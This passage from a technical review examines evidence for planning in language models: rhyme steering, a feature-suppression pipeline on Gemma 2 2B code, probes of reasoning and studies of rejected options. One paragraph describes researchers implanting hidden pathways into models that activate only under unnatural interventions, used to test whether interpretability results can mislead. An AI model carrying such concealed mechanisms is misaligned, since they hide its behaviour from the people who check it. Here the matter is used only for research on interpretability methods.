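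This experiment is more informative about the second criterion than the overall rhyme rate is, because it shows rhyme information influencing a word before the rhyme. In the first couplet, the new word also prepares for the rhyme, since "sun and" strongly favours "rain". In the other couplets, "Bathed in golden" clearly prepares for "light", but "quite" suits almost any adjective, and "the ages they" leaves many verbs open. The experiment measured only the model's preference at one point in each line and did not test whether the new words made the new rhyme more likely.

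Maar and colleagues analysed only four couplets, at points they chose because steering had a large effect there. The percentages therefore describe the route by which steering affects the prediction when it has an effect, not how often a line prepares for its rhyme. They also found that the heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model answers questions, so this route seems specific to rhyme.

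### Why the conclusions differ

Maar and colleagues report backward planning in every model they tested, but Hanna and Ameisen find little sign of it in couplets. Differences between models can't fully explain this disagreement, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, which scored above chance on regeneration like the rest. Models may still differ in how much they prepare, and Hanna and Ameisen did not test Gemma2 9B, the model with the two heads.

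Ma and Rui tested 14 models but scored only the final rhyme, so their results can't show whether the words before it prepare for it. The prompts they list also supply the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Either rhyme could follow those three words.

Differences between the steering methods probably explain part of the conflict. A vector of average differences contains everything that distinguishes two sets of lines, including words and subjects that go with a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen changed features that respond to the sounds of short word pieces, and their search missed many of the relevant features. The average-difference vector should therefore change more of the line, because it may capture more of a real plan and may also add a subject that happens to suit the rhyme.

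Steering results can also depend heavily on the choice of feature and strength. In one of Jacopin's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, replacing a single injected feature with another increased the largest effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability, though the target word still reached a probability of only 0.9%. In his tests on different models and transcoders, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. Hanna and Ameisen chose their multipliers by manual search, whereas Maar and colleagues kept one multiplier but selected the best layer and position.

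A similar discrepancy appears within a single model. In Jacopin's earlier study, steering with average differences got Gemma 2 2B to produce a chosen rhyme less than 0.5% of the time for each of 20 rhyme groups. When he later reran the protocol from Maar and colleagues on the same model, its rhyme rate rose by 20 points. Failing to steer a line is therefore weak evidence that the model has no plan for it.

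The two tests also compare different things. Regeneration compares a line with lines written for other rhymes, so a subject that suits the rhyme raises the score. Hanna and Ameisen compare original and steered words that follow the same first line, so both share its subject. The two results are compatible if subject matter explains most of the regeneration scores for unsteered lines.

It is less clear whether the difference in measures also explains the scores for steered lines. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "-ight" words complete 4% of original lines and 12% of steered lines when the first line is missing. The words in the steered lines then multiply the odds of the new rhyme by about 3.3. If steering produces the new rhyme after 40% of the original lines, and the words add their influence independently, the new rhyme should follow about 69% of the steered lines, and Hanna and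 Ameisen would have seen a gap that large.

The real influence of the words could be much smaller than in this example. It might also combine with steering in a less simple way. For example, steering might fully determine the rhyme in some lines and fail completely in others, leaving the words little influence in either case. Neither group ran the other's test, so we can't tell from the published results which of these possibilities is right. A direct comparison would apply both tests to the same lines, written by the same model under the same steering.

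The findings agree more closely on how far preparation extends. The clearest examples from both groups are short phrases, such as "sun and rain" and "in the night", in which a few words lead up to the target. A model could prepare for the last word of a line in this way even if it retrieved the rhyme sound late in the line. The line could then pass the regeneration test even if the model had written the first half before selecting a rhyme word.

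## Telling planning from improvisation in code

Planning is harder to locate in code than in a couplet, where researchers know in advance where the planned word will appear and how it should sound. In a program, the model could be preparing for any token it has yet to write. Nainani and colleagues therefore built a semi-automated pipeline that searches a finished text for features that meet their definition of planning. They applied it to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders that decompose the output of each MLP.

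### How the pipeline works

A complete search would suppress every feature at every position. With 26 layers, 16,384 features per layer and a text of 100 tokens, that means about 42 million tests. (The paper gives 4.2 million, apparently a slip in the multiplication.) The pipeline needs far fewer. For each token that the model writes, it goes through five steps:

1. Find the circuit behind that token. The pipeline ranks features by their estimated effect on the token and keeps the smallest set that recovers at least 60% of the original prediction when all other features are zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of layer, feature and position.
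2. Keep the features that point to a later token, meaning that the later token is among the ten or so that the feature's vector promotes most. Features at the same layer and position that promote the same token form a cluster, with about 50 members on average.
3. Suppress each cluster as a whole at several strengths, and let the model rewrite the text. A cluster survives if the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the target changes, and the target disappears.
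4. Work backwards through the positions where a surviving cluster is active, to find the earliest one where suppression still removes the target.
5. Take the remaining features and test whether they affect the target at the position just before it. If they do, and have no earlier effect, the model was improvising.

Removing features one at a time would make the first step too slow, so Nainani and colleagues estimate the effects from gradients. If a feature has activation $a$ and $m$ is the probability of the next token, the estimated effect of removing the feature is

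$$-\,a\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{(1-k/10)\,a},$$

which averages the slope of $m$ at ten points between the feature's normal value and zero.

The pipeline then gives each feature one of four labels:

| Label | Does the feature promote a later token? | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Yes | At an early position, it changes the text and removes the target |
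| Improvisation | Yes | It matters only just before the target |
| Neither | No | Any effect is irrelevant to the label |
| Can't say | Yes | The text turns to nonsense, or the target was already in the prompt |

### One couplet and 60 programs

Gemma finished the couplet about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The pipeline found no planning anywhere in the line, in contrast to the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nainani and colleagues then examined the circuit for "habit" by hand and found features for short sounds such as "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last position. The researchers' working hypothesis is that Gemma combines cues of sound and meaning late to select the rhyme. This is a single couplet, but Jacopin also found that the line break in Gemma 2 2B had no measurable influence on the rhyme.

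The programs came from Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a collection of 974 short Python tasks with tests. Nainani and colleagues kept the tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved and analysed the first 60. The pipeline labelled 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They found no clear rule separating the two groups of tasks, and the label could change from one token to the next in the same program.

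The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had been spread at random among the 24 tasks, the chance of all six being planning tasks would be about 1.3%. The difference is probably real, but planning may not be the cause. The paper does not explain how it combines verdicts on single tokens into a label for a whole task. If one qualifying token is enough, longer programs are more likely to be labeled as planned, and they are also easier to get wrong.

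Nainani and colleagues also ran the pipeline on the base model and concluded that this model often plans too, but chooses its targets badly. In one task, the model had features for both "2" and "-", and wrote the incorrect formula $1+2(n-1)$. When they suppressed the features for "-", the model wrote the correct formula. They describe "2" as the correct plan and "-" as a competing one. However, the incorrect formula also contains a 2, so a feature for "2" doesn't show that the model was planning the correct formula.

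### Sorting pairs by their second element

One task asks for a function that sorts pairs such as `('English', 88)` by their second value. Gemma writes `return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. The part after the comma makes Python sort the pairs by the element at index 1, which is the second because indexes start at 0. Nainani and colleagues argue that the model writes the comma because it is already planning the "1", which comes eight tokens later.

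Their evidence is a feature in layer 0, the first layer, that is active on the word "sorted" and promotes "1" more than any other token. When they suppressed features for "1" with a coefficient of −80, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of a comma and ended the function with `return sorted(marks)`. The shortened function sorts by the first element and fails the test.

The case meets the definition, but all three changes follow from the closing bracket. Once the model closes the bracket, the function is complete, so "key", "lambda" and "1" no longer appear. Any feature that supports the comma would have the same effect, whichever later token it promotes. This feature might only represent that a call to `sorted` often takes a second argument.

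Two further tests would separate these explanations. In the first, a researcher could suppress the feature but supply the comma. If the model still wrote `key=lambda x: x[1]`, the feature would have affected only the comma. In the second, the researcher could ask for triples sorted by their third value. A plan for the index should then switch from "1" to "2", whereas a feature for second arguments would stay the same.

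### Can a first-layer feature hold a plan?

Another planning case is more doubtful. The task is to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers. Gemma writes the formula `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. For the first bracket, the pipeline reports a plan for the later "2" and traces it back 162 tokens, to a layer-0 feature on the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". With the features suppressed, Gemma writes `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1`, which is wrong.

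The activation on "find" cannot contain this plan, because the words "tetrahedral number" come after it. Up to that point the prompt contains only a standard introduction. Another task in the collection opens with the same words and then asks for tuples, so the activation on "find" is identical in both tasks and can't hold information about a formula that only one of them needs.

The feature may still affect the program, since the word "find" is part of the instruction. Probably the feature has several meanings, and "2" is among its top ten tokens by coincidence. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features pass both tests although only one of their top ten tokens fits the task and the rest seem unrelated. The appendix also lists the suppressed token as "1" instead of "2", which adds further doubt, because "1" already occurs in the prompt and remains in the steered output.

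The feature on "sorted" is different because the model has already read the whole task, including the words "second value", so information about the index could have reached that position. But a layer-0 feature comes after only one round of attention and one MLP, so the model has done little computation that could turn "second value" into the index 1.

Research on early features also gives reason to doubt that they are plans. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they listed the tokens that its vector promotes, as the pipeline does, and checked whether amplifying the feature made the model more likely to write those tokens. Amplification typically did not have this effect for features in the first half of the network. These early features mainly detect words in the input, while the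 features that drive the output tend to be in the last third.

Arad and colleagues turn this check into an output score, which takes one extra run of the model per feature. Discarding features with low scores made steering two to three times as effective. The same filter could remove many false plans from the pipeline. It might also remove some real ones, since the score measures only the effect on the next token, and a planning feature could act through other features until the model reaches its target.

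The paper's third detailed planning case is more convincing. The task is to form the largest number from a list of digits, and Gemma begins with `digits.sort()`. On the tab just before "digits", after the model has read the whole task, a layer 17 feature that promotes "sort" is active. With the feature suppressed, the model wrote a fluent program that only finds the largest single digit. Unlike in the closing bracket case, the model had plenty of room to sort the digits later in the program, but it never did. Even so, "sort" is only two tokens after "digits", a distance similar to that in "an accountant". The paper also lacks the random-feature and direct-effect controls that Hanna and Ameisen used for articles.

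### When suppression breaks the text

Nainani and colleagues spent much of their effort on cases they could not label. In one, they suppressed features for a later minus sign when the model was about to write the variable name `max_num`. The model instead produced `digits = len(digits)` followed by rows of quotation marks. In another, suppressing features for an opening bracket made the model repeat the word "the". They suggest setting limits on repetition and perplexity to reject such outputs automatically.

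These limits would catch nonsense, but an abnormal internal state can also produce fluent output. The pipeline subtracts up to 100 times the combined vectors of a cluster, which may produce activations that never occur in ordinary use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that even much milder interventions, such as passing an activation through a sparse autoencoder, move activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and that pathway may happen to produce the expected answer. Grant, Han and colleagues partly address this problem by adding a training penalty that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones.

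Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, but an unnatural activation could switch them on. Liu and Chen could also turn the pathways off, so they knew which interventions had succeeded only because of the pathways. Measuring how far an altered activation lay from its natural neighbours did little to identify these misleading interventions, and in one task they tended to produce activations that lay closer.

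Their own test looks at later layers instead. It runs the intervention again while holding every later neuron within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer. Let $d$ be the difference between the scores of the two possible answers after the intervention, and $d_{\text{held}}$ the difference in the second run. The test measures

$$\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(d)\,(d-d_{\text{held}})\bigr)}{\text{typical natural } |d|},$$

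which is high if the answer depends on unnatural activity. The test worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. It was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, and Liu and Chen describe this as an open problem.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In one subject–verb agreement test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions did, but they were designed to avoid the direction the model normally uses. Ordinary patching therefore seems to rarely succeed through the wrong mechanism. But these experiments didn't include suppression as strong as the pipeline's, so they can't rule out this problem in its results.

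### Targets chosen with hindsight

The pipeline starts from a finished program and accepts any later token as a possible target, which gives coincidences many chances. Suppose a circuit has 25,000 members and each promotes ten tokens. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. If the lists were random, each later token would still appear in about one of them:

$$\frac{25{,}000\times 10}{256{,}000}\approx 1.$$

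Real lists are not random, and common tokens such as "1" probably appear in many more of them than chance would predict. The suppression test removes some of these coincidences, but the sorting case shows that a feature can pass the test by affecting only the next token.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It warns that interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, and recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. One such test for the pipeline would be to count how many features point to tokens from the solution of an unrelated task. If that count were about as high as the count for the real solution, the matches would be little evidence of planning.

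Nainani and colleagues have proposed, but not yet tried, a different safeguard, which is to name the targets before the model writes them. At each token, a program would list the features that promote words absent from the text so far. The model would then continue, and researchers could check how many of the predicted words appeared.

A feature that matches the right token may still represent the wrong meaning. Jacopin searched about 2.5 million transcoder features of Gemma 2 2B for programming terms and found 1,883 apparent matches, none of which was specific to code. The features for "for", the Python keyword that starts a loop, also promoted the German "für" and the Indonesian "untuk", so they represented the English preposition. Those for "long" represented duration, not the number type. Nainani and colleagues used a different set of features, but their pipeline's ranking of tokens could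 produce the same error.

Nainani and colleagues suggest excluding features with several meanings by requiring a minimum interpretability score, which measures how well an automatic description predicts when a feature is active. This may not be strict enough. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with some components kept at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well when used to edit the model's knowledge. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a feature corresponds to something the model represents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes a statistical method that limits the share of false discoveries among accepted features.

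### Targets already in the prompt

In a task to find tuples whose elements are all divisible by $k$, Gemma writes `if all(element % k == 0 for element in tup)`. At the "==", the pipeline found features for the later "for", and suppressing them removed that word. But the line above already contained a "for", so the features might have reflected that earlier word instead. Nainani and colleagues label such cases "can't say" and exclude them from their totals.

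This is a sensible precaution, but it excludes a lot of code. Programs constantly reuse keywords, brackets and variable names, and a model could plan to use any of them again. The rule also misses prompts that imply the target without containing it. The sorting task never contains the digit 1, but it mentions the "second value", and a model could refer back to that phrase when it reaches the index. Renaming a variable throughout the prompt would be a better test for names. If the feature followed the new name only at positions leading up to its next use, repetition would be a less likely explanation.

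### Strengths, thresholds and clusters

Several of the pipeline's settings are choices, including the 60% recovery threshold, the number of promoted tokens it considers, and the suppression strength, which matters most. Suppression strength ranges from 60 to 100 in the published examples. A cluster can pass if any strength tried removes the target without breaking the text, so trying more strengths makes a positive result more likely.

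No single steering strength suits every case. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect of steering varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. Arad and colleagues use a fixed rule rather than choosing by eye, selecting the strength with the best ratio of steering success to perplexity. Researchers using the pipeline could choose such a rule on one set of tasks and apply it unchanged to another. They could also report how many tasks count as planning at each strength.

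Suppressing features in clusters creates another difficulty. The definition requires a single feature to have the effect, but the pipeline first tests about 50 together. Let $E(C)$ be the effect of changing a whole cluster and $E(f)$ the effect of changing one member. Then

$$E(C)=\sum_{f\in C}E(f)+\text{interactions},$$

and the last term can be large. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an example from GPT-2 small, in a task where the model has to choose the right name to complete a sentence. Replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads reduced its preference for the correct name less than replacing the outputs of just 26 did. A cluster might thus pass although none of its members would pass alone, or fail because its members cancel out. Vaidyanathan, who also worked on the pipeline, and colleagues recommend measuring the interactions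 and treating large ones as a warning that individual effects are misleading.

Even a single feature with a reliable effect may not represent what its label suggests. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that infinitely many directions in a layer can have equivalent effects on the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says that successful steering identifies a "control handle", and that it takes further evidence to show that the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept. Even if suppressing a "sort" feature stops the model from sorting, researchers would also need to find the feature active in other programs that sort, and inactive in similar programs that don't, to show that the model normally relies on it.

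### What the features leave out

The problems described so far mostly cause the pipeline to detect plans that don't exist, but it can also miss real ones. It examines only features of MLP outputs, although attention carries information between positions. The circuits need to recover only 60% of each prediction, so a plan could lie in the rest. The autoencoders were also slightly mismatched to the instruction-tuned model because their training data came from the base model.

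Sparse autoencoders may miss many features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested found only 7% to 9% of the features, even though those three accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth found 43%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders found were common. If a feature for a particular planned word is rare, an autoencoder is likely to miss it.

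Transcoders may recover a model's features better than sparse autoencoders do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both on a model whose true features were known. The average similarity between recovered and true output vectors was 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder, where 1 is a perfect match. But according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), it is still unclear whether transcoders break down a model's computation faithfully.

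Copying whole activations between runs avoids missing features, because it transfers everything at a position. This works for code if two tasks differ in one detail, such as sorting by the first or the second value. A researcher could copy the activation on "sorted" from one run to the other and see whether the index in the generated code changes. However, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) points out that copying at a single position generally can't show whether an effect carries over when another part of the circuit changes, and proposes running the untested combinations of interventions directly.

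## How far ahead, and over how many alternatives

The two criteria concern a single planned word, which only has to be two or more tokens ahead. In everyday use, planning suggests more, as when someone planning a journey thinks many days ahead and chooses between routes. Researchers have looked for both distance and choice in language models. They measure the horizon, which is how far ahead an activation carries information, and they look for evidence of choice in traces of continuations that the model could have written but didn't.

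### Horizons from shared information

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, wanted to measure a model's horizon without training a probe to predict later text. They use the mutual information between the activations on a prompt and the activation behind a later token. Nobody can estimate this directly for hundreds of thousands of numbers, so they compress the activations first:

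1. One network turns the activations on the whole prompt, in every layer but the last, into one of 256 codes. It learns the codes by trying to reconstruct the activations from them.
2. Another network does the same for the final-layer activation that produces a later token, using 64 codes.
3. The researchers count how often each pair of codes occurs together over many texts.

If $Z$ is the code for the prompt and $Z_\tau$ the code for the activation that produces a token after $\tau$ others, the counts give

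$$I(Z;Z_\tau)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Neither network is trained to predict later text, so neither can compute a later token on its own, as a powerful probe might. But the codes are very coarse. In one task, a single code replaced an average of 591,360 numbers, and the reconstruction error was 75% as large as the activations. The codes could easily lose a plan that took up a small part of the activations. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also divide each result by the largest value in the same experiment, so their curves show where the shared information is concentrated but not how much there is.

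They trained small models with GPT-3 Small's architecture on two artificial tasks. In the first, the models continued sentences from an invented grammar. The shared information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. In the second, the models read a shuffled list of connections and wrote a route from a start node to a goal. Here the information did not steadily decline: on routes with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's activations shared more information with the second node than with the first, which suggests that the models worked backwards from the goal. Huang and colleagues found a similar backward search in their simplified model of the star task.

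For natural text, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues worked backward, examining which earlier activations share information with the next tokens. Those in the last layers and at the most recent 16 tokens shared the most. This result describes how the model uses past context, so it doesn't show how far ahead the model plans in ordinary prose.

### Whether the definition needs a minimum distance

A long horizon can come from the text alone. For example, the model that counts in twos has an unlimited horizon if it starts from a random number, because that number determines all the later ones. Requiring a minimum distance would still include the counting but exclude short cases of planning such as "an accountant". It seems better to keep distance out of the definition and report, for each case of planning, how far ahead both criteria hold.

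### When the final answer becomes readable

Written reasoning is a good place to look for long planning horizons, because the answer may come thousands of tokens after the reasoning begins. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 tasks to predict the final answer from activations throughout the reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on these tasks.

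In the Parity task, models must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They reason by going through the digits one at a time. In the specially trained model, the probe gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit. The probability then jumped from 0.51 to 0.97, compared with a jump from 0.51 to 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. Xu and colleagues call this planning horizon "myopic".

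The result is clear, but it is stronger evidence about computation than about planning. Without written reasoning, the models' answers to Parity were close to random, so the models probably could not have computed the answer in advance. A model can still have a plan for finding an answer it hasn't computed, just as a person can decide to count the coins in a jar. Probes could predict tokens further ahead on Parity than on general-knowledge questions, but this is weak evidence of such a plan, because text that goes through digits in order is easy to predict anyway.

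On knowledge and common-sense questions, the probes beat chance within the first few tokens of reasoning, but they were less accurate than the model itself when it answered without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early activations contain a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a planned chain of steps.

### Reading the answer or the next word

A model often names several candidates while it reasons, and a probe for the final answer may only detect the name that is about to appear. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved correctly. They trained two probes on the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one to predict that candidate and the other to predict the final answer. The probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4%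 for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

They also replaced this activation with one taken from just before the model named a different candidate. The model then named that other candidate within the next few tokens in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, about as rarely as without the swap.

The pattern reversed when Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. The final answer was easier for the probe to predict than the next option the model would mention. Even before the model had written any option letter, the probe beat a constant guess by 40 percentage points. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was not simply solving the questions itself. The two experiments differ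 in model, task, probe and position, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some probes did not train properly. But the contrast resembles the one Xu and colleagues found between knowledge questions and tasks like Parity.

### When a model commits to an answer

Because a probe can read an answer that the model has not settled on, some researchers measure the model's own preference at successive points in its reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that this preference often becomes stable in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping the model at that point shortened its reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports instead that the model's answer usually becomes correct and stays correct only near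 the end.

These findings are less contradictory than they look, because in the second, a model counts as committed only if its answer is right, which excludes a model that settles early on a wrong answer and never changes it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring when the preference becomes stable, whether or not it is correct. The tasks also differ, and a model has less to commit to early in a long calculation.

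Models may form decisions about actions earlier than decisions about answers. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, and in some cases the probe was correct before the model had written any reasoning. Steering along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. After a reversal, the model's reasoning often justified the new decision. If the direction represents the decision itself, the result comes close to meeting both criteria over a whole passage of text. The direction could also represent a general inclination to use tools, which would affect the reasoning and the decision separately.

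Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, argue that commitment grows as a model reads more of its own output. They had two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, write sequences of 60 random guesses at people's heights, then predicted later guesses from earlier activations. Predictions were worse for guesses further ahead. Predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the sequence went on, until the activations explained nearly 80% of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's.

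This is weak evidence of commitment. Each regression used thousands of numbers per activation to fit 69 sequences, and the paper describes no test on new sequences. The models also generated the most probable token at every step, so they may have produced repetitive patterns that are easy to predict.

### Continuations the model does not take

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also used the route-finding task to look for alternatives. Each graph contained two correct routes and a decoy that started in the same place but never reached the goal. When a model had written one correct route, they measured how much information the prompt's activations shared with the other correct route, and divided this by the information shared with the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the activations contain more information about the unused route than about the decoy.

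| Training | Short routes: ratio | Short routes: accuracy | Long routes: ratio | Long routes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Next two tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that information about alternatives weakens as routes get longer. However, the drop from 7.60 for short routes to 1.45 for long ones may partly reflect a difference in method, because they compressed each short route into one code but averaged over individual nodes for long routes.

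It is also unclear whether the models considered the second route as an option. A model working backwards from the goal would reach nodes on both correct routes and none on the decoy. Its activations would then contain information about both routes even if it followed whichever one it found first.

When a model reasons in writing, the alternatives are the other answers it might have reached. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a way to estimate how likely each answer is. At each token of a response, the researcher tries other likely tokens, lets the model continue many times, and records how often each final answer results. In GPT-3.5, a single token could abruptly change which answer was likely.

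In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations contain this distribution of answers by training linear probes to predict it for ten questions answered by Llama-3.2 3B. The average error (KL divergence) was 0.11 with Llama's own activations and 0.19 with those of Gemma-2 2B on the same text. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Most of the information was therefore available to any capable model given the text, though Llama's activations seem to add something. The probes were tested on different tokens from the same ten questions, which makes the task easier because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and similar distributions.

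Zur and colleagues also steered the model towards a particular answer. In a question about the sale of a book, steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", after which it almost never worked. But by then the word was in the text, so the model could keep to its answer without an internal commitment.

Information about alternatives is probably too common to be a useful requirement for planning, because every next-token distribution covers several continuations, whether or not the model has planned any of them. The requirement would also exclude clear cases of preparation, such as a model choosing an article to suit the only noun that fits the sentence. A probe can't show whether a model compares its options, which is the more interesting question. Lindsey and colleagues came closer with "rabbit" and "habit", because when they suppressed one candidate,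 the model wrote the other.

### Separating content, computation and guidance

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, examines what it would take to show that a model represents an option it rejects. The paper distinguishes three claims:

- Content: the activations contain information about a possible future.
- Computation: the model constructs or updates that information while making its decision.
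- Guidance: the information helps to cause the decision.

Evidence that a model stores a fact about a rejected option does not show that it explored the option, and evidence that it explored the option does not show that this affected its choice. Sion's experiments test only whether the model stores such facts.

In one experiment, Gemma-4-31B is given a description of a branching graph and answers A or B, depending on which first move leads to the better reward. From the activation just before the answer, a probe predicts which of six candidate nodes lies two steps along the branch that the model will reject. Each graph is paired with another that has the same correct choice but a different rejected branch, and the probe scores only if it is right for both. Random guessing would succeed in $1/36$ of the pairs, or about 0.028.

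Sion fixed the method in advance and ran the test once, on 293 pairs. The probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195.

### Why the first test failed

The probe represented each candidate by the input vectors of its label, which are the same in every graph. Later checks showed that, with these vectors, it could not identify even the nodes that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. The score of 0.020 is therefore weak evidence about what the model represents.

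Sion then represented each candidate by the activation on its label as the model read the graph. The score rose to about 0.69. This looks like a success, but only two nodes lie two steps from the start, one on each branch. If they are $x$ and $y$, and the chosen branch contains $c$, the rejected node is

$$u=\{x,y\}\setminus\{c\}.$$

A probe that detects the chosen node can identify the rejected one by elimination. Sion built a decoder that did this, and it scored 0.818, higher than the probe for the rejected node itself. A high score on this task therefore can't show that the model represents the rejected branch. Any experiment with two options has the same problem, and more data would not solve it. The comparison with a decoy in the route-finding study is less affected by this problem, because knowing the chosen route rules out the same nodes for the other correct route and for the decoy.

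### Paired worlds

Sion solved this by changing the rejected branch and holding constant everything else the probe could use. Suppose the model will choose A, and the rejected branch contains two nodes, P and Q. In one world P leads to a reward and Q to a dead end, and in the paired world their roles are reversed. The probe has to predict which node leads to the reward.

The sentences that differ between the two worlds come after P and Q in the prompt. A transformer's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations on P and Q are identical in both worlds. Sion confirmed that they match bit for bit. A decoder that uses only these activations and the model's choice must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is right in at most one of them and its accuracy can't exceed 0.5. Any reliable accuracy above 0.5 must come from the activation just before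 the answer.

Sion also corrected the scoring. The original plan was to count the pairs in which the probe was right in both worlds, with chance at 0.25. But a probe that switches its answer between the two worlds is either right in both or wrong in both, so it would score 0.50 even with no information about which world is which. In a simulation, such a probe counted as a success every time under the original rule. Sion therefore scored each world separately, which made chance 0.5.

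This time Sion checked the probe before interpreting its result. The probe identified the first node on the chosen branch among twelve candidates with an accuracy of 0.886, and the chosen branch's continuation with an accuracy of 0.756. For the rejected branch, its accuracy was 0.521 (95% interval 0.480 to 0.557), which is not significantly different from chance ($p=0.18$).

### Why a null result does not show absence

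This null result is more informative than the first one because the checks show that the probe can detect information about the chosen branch. But information about a rejected branch might be weaker or take another form, so the probe could miss it. The data also don't rule out a small effect. Sion estimates that if the true accuracy were about 0.52, a further test with 600 groups of related graphs would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting the effect.

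The probe also read only one position, the end of the prompt, where the model may already have chosen a branch and no longer need the details of the other. Another of Sion's results suggests that the position matters. When the differing sentences came before P and Q, so that the activations on those nodes could reflect the difference, the probe's accuracy rose to 0.703. The activations did contain information about the rejected branch in that version of the task, although Sion had not planned this comparison as a formal test.

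Finally, the rejected branch in these graphs was always the worse one. In the route-finding task, by contrast, both routes were correct, and the models had trained on millions of similar graphs. A model could well keep information about a second good route but discard a bad one as soon as it has compared the rewards. To test this, a researcher could give the same model some graphs with two equally good branches and others with one good and one bad, and read the activations at several positions before the answer.
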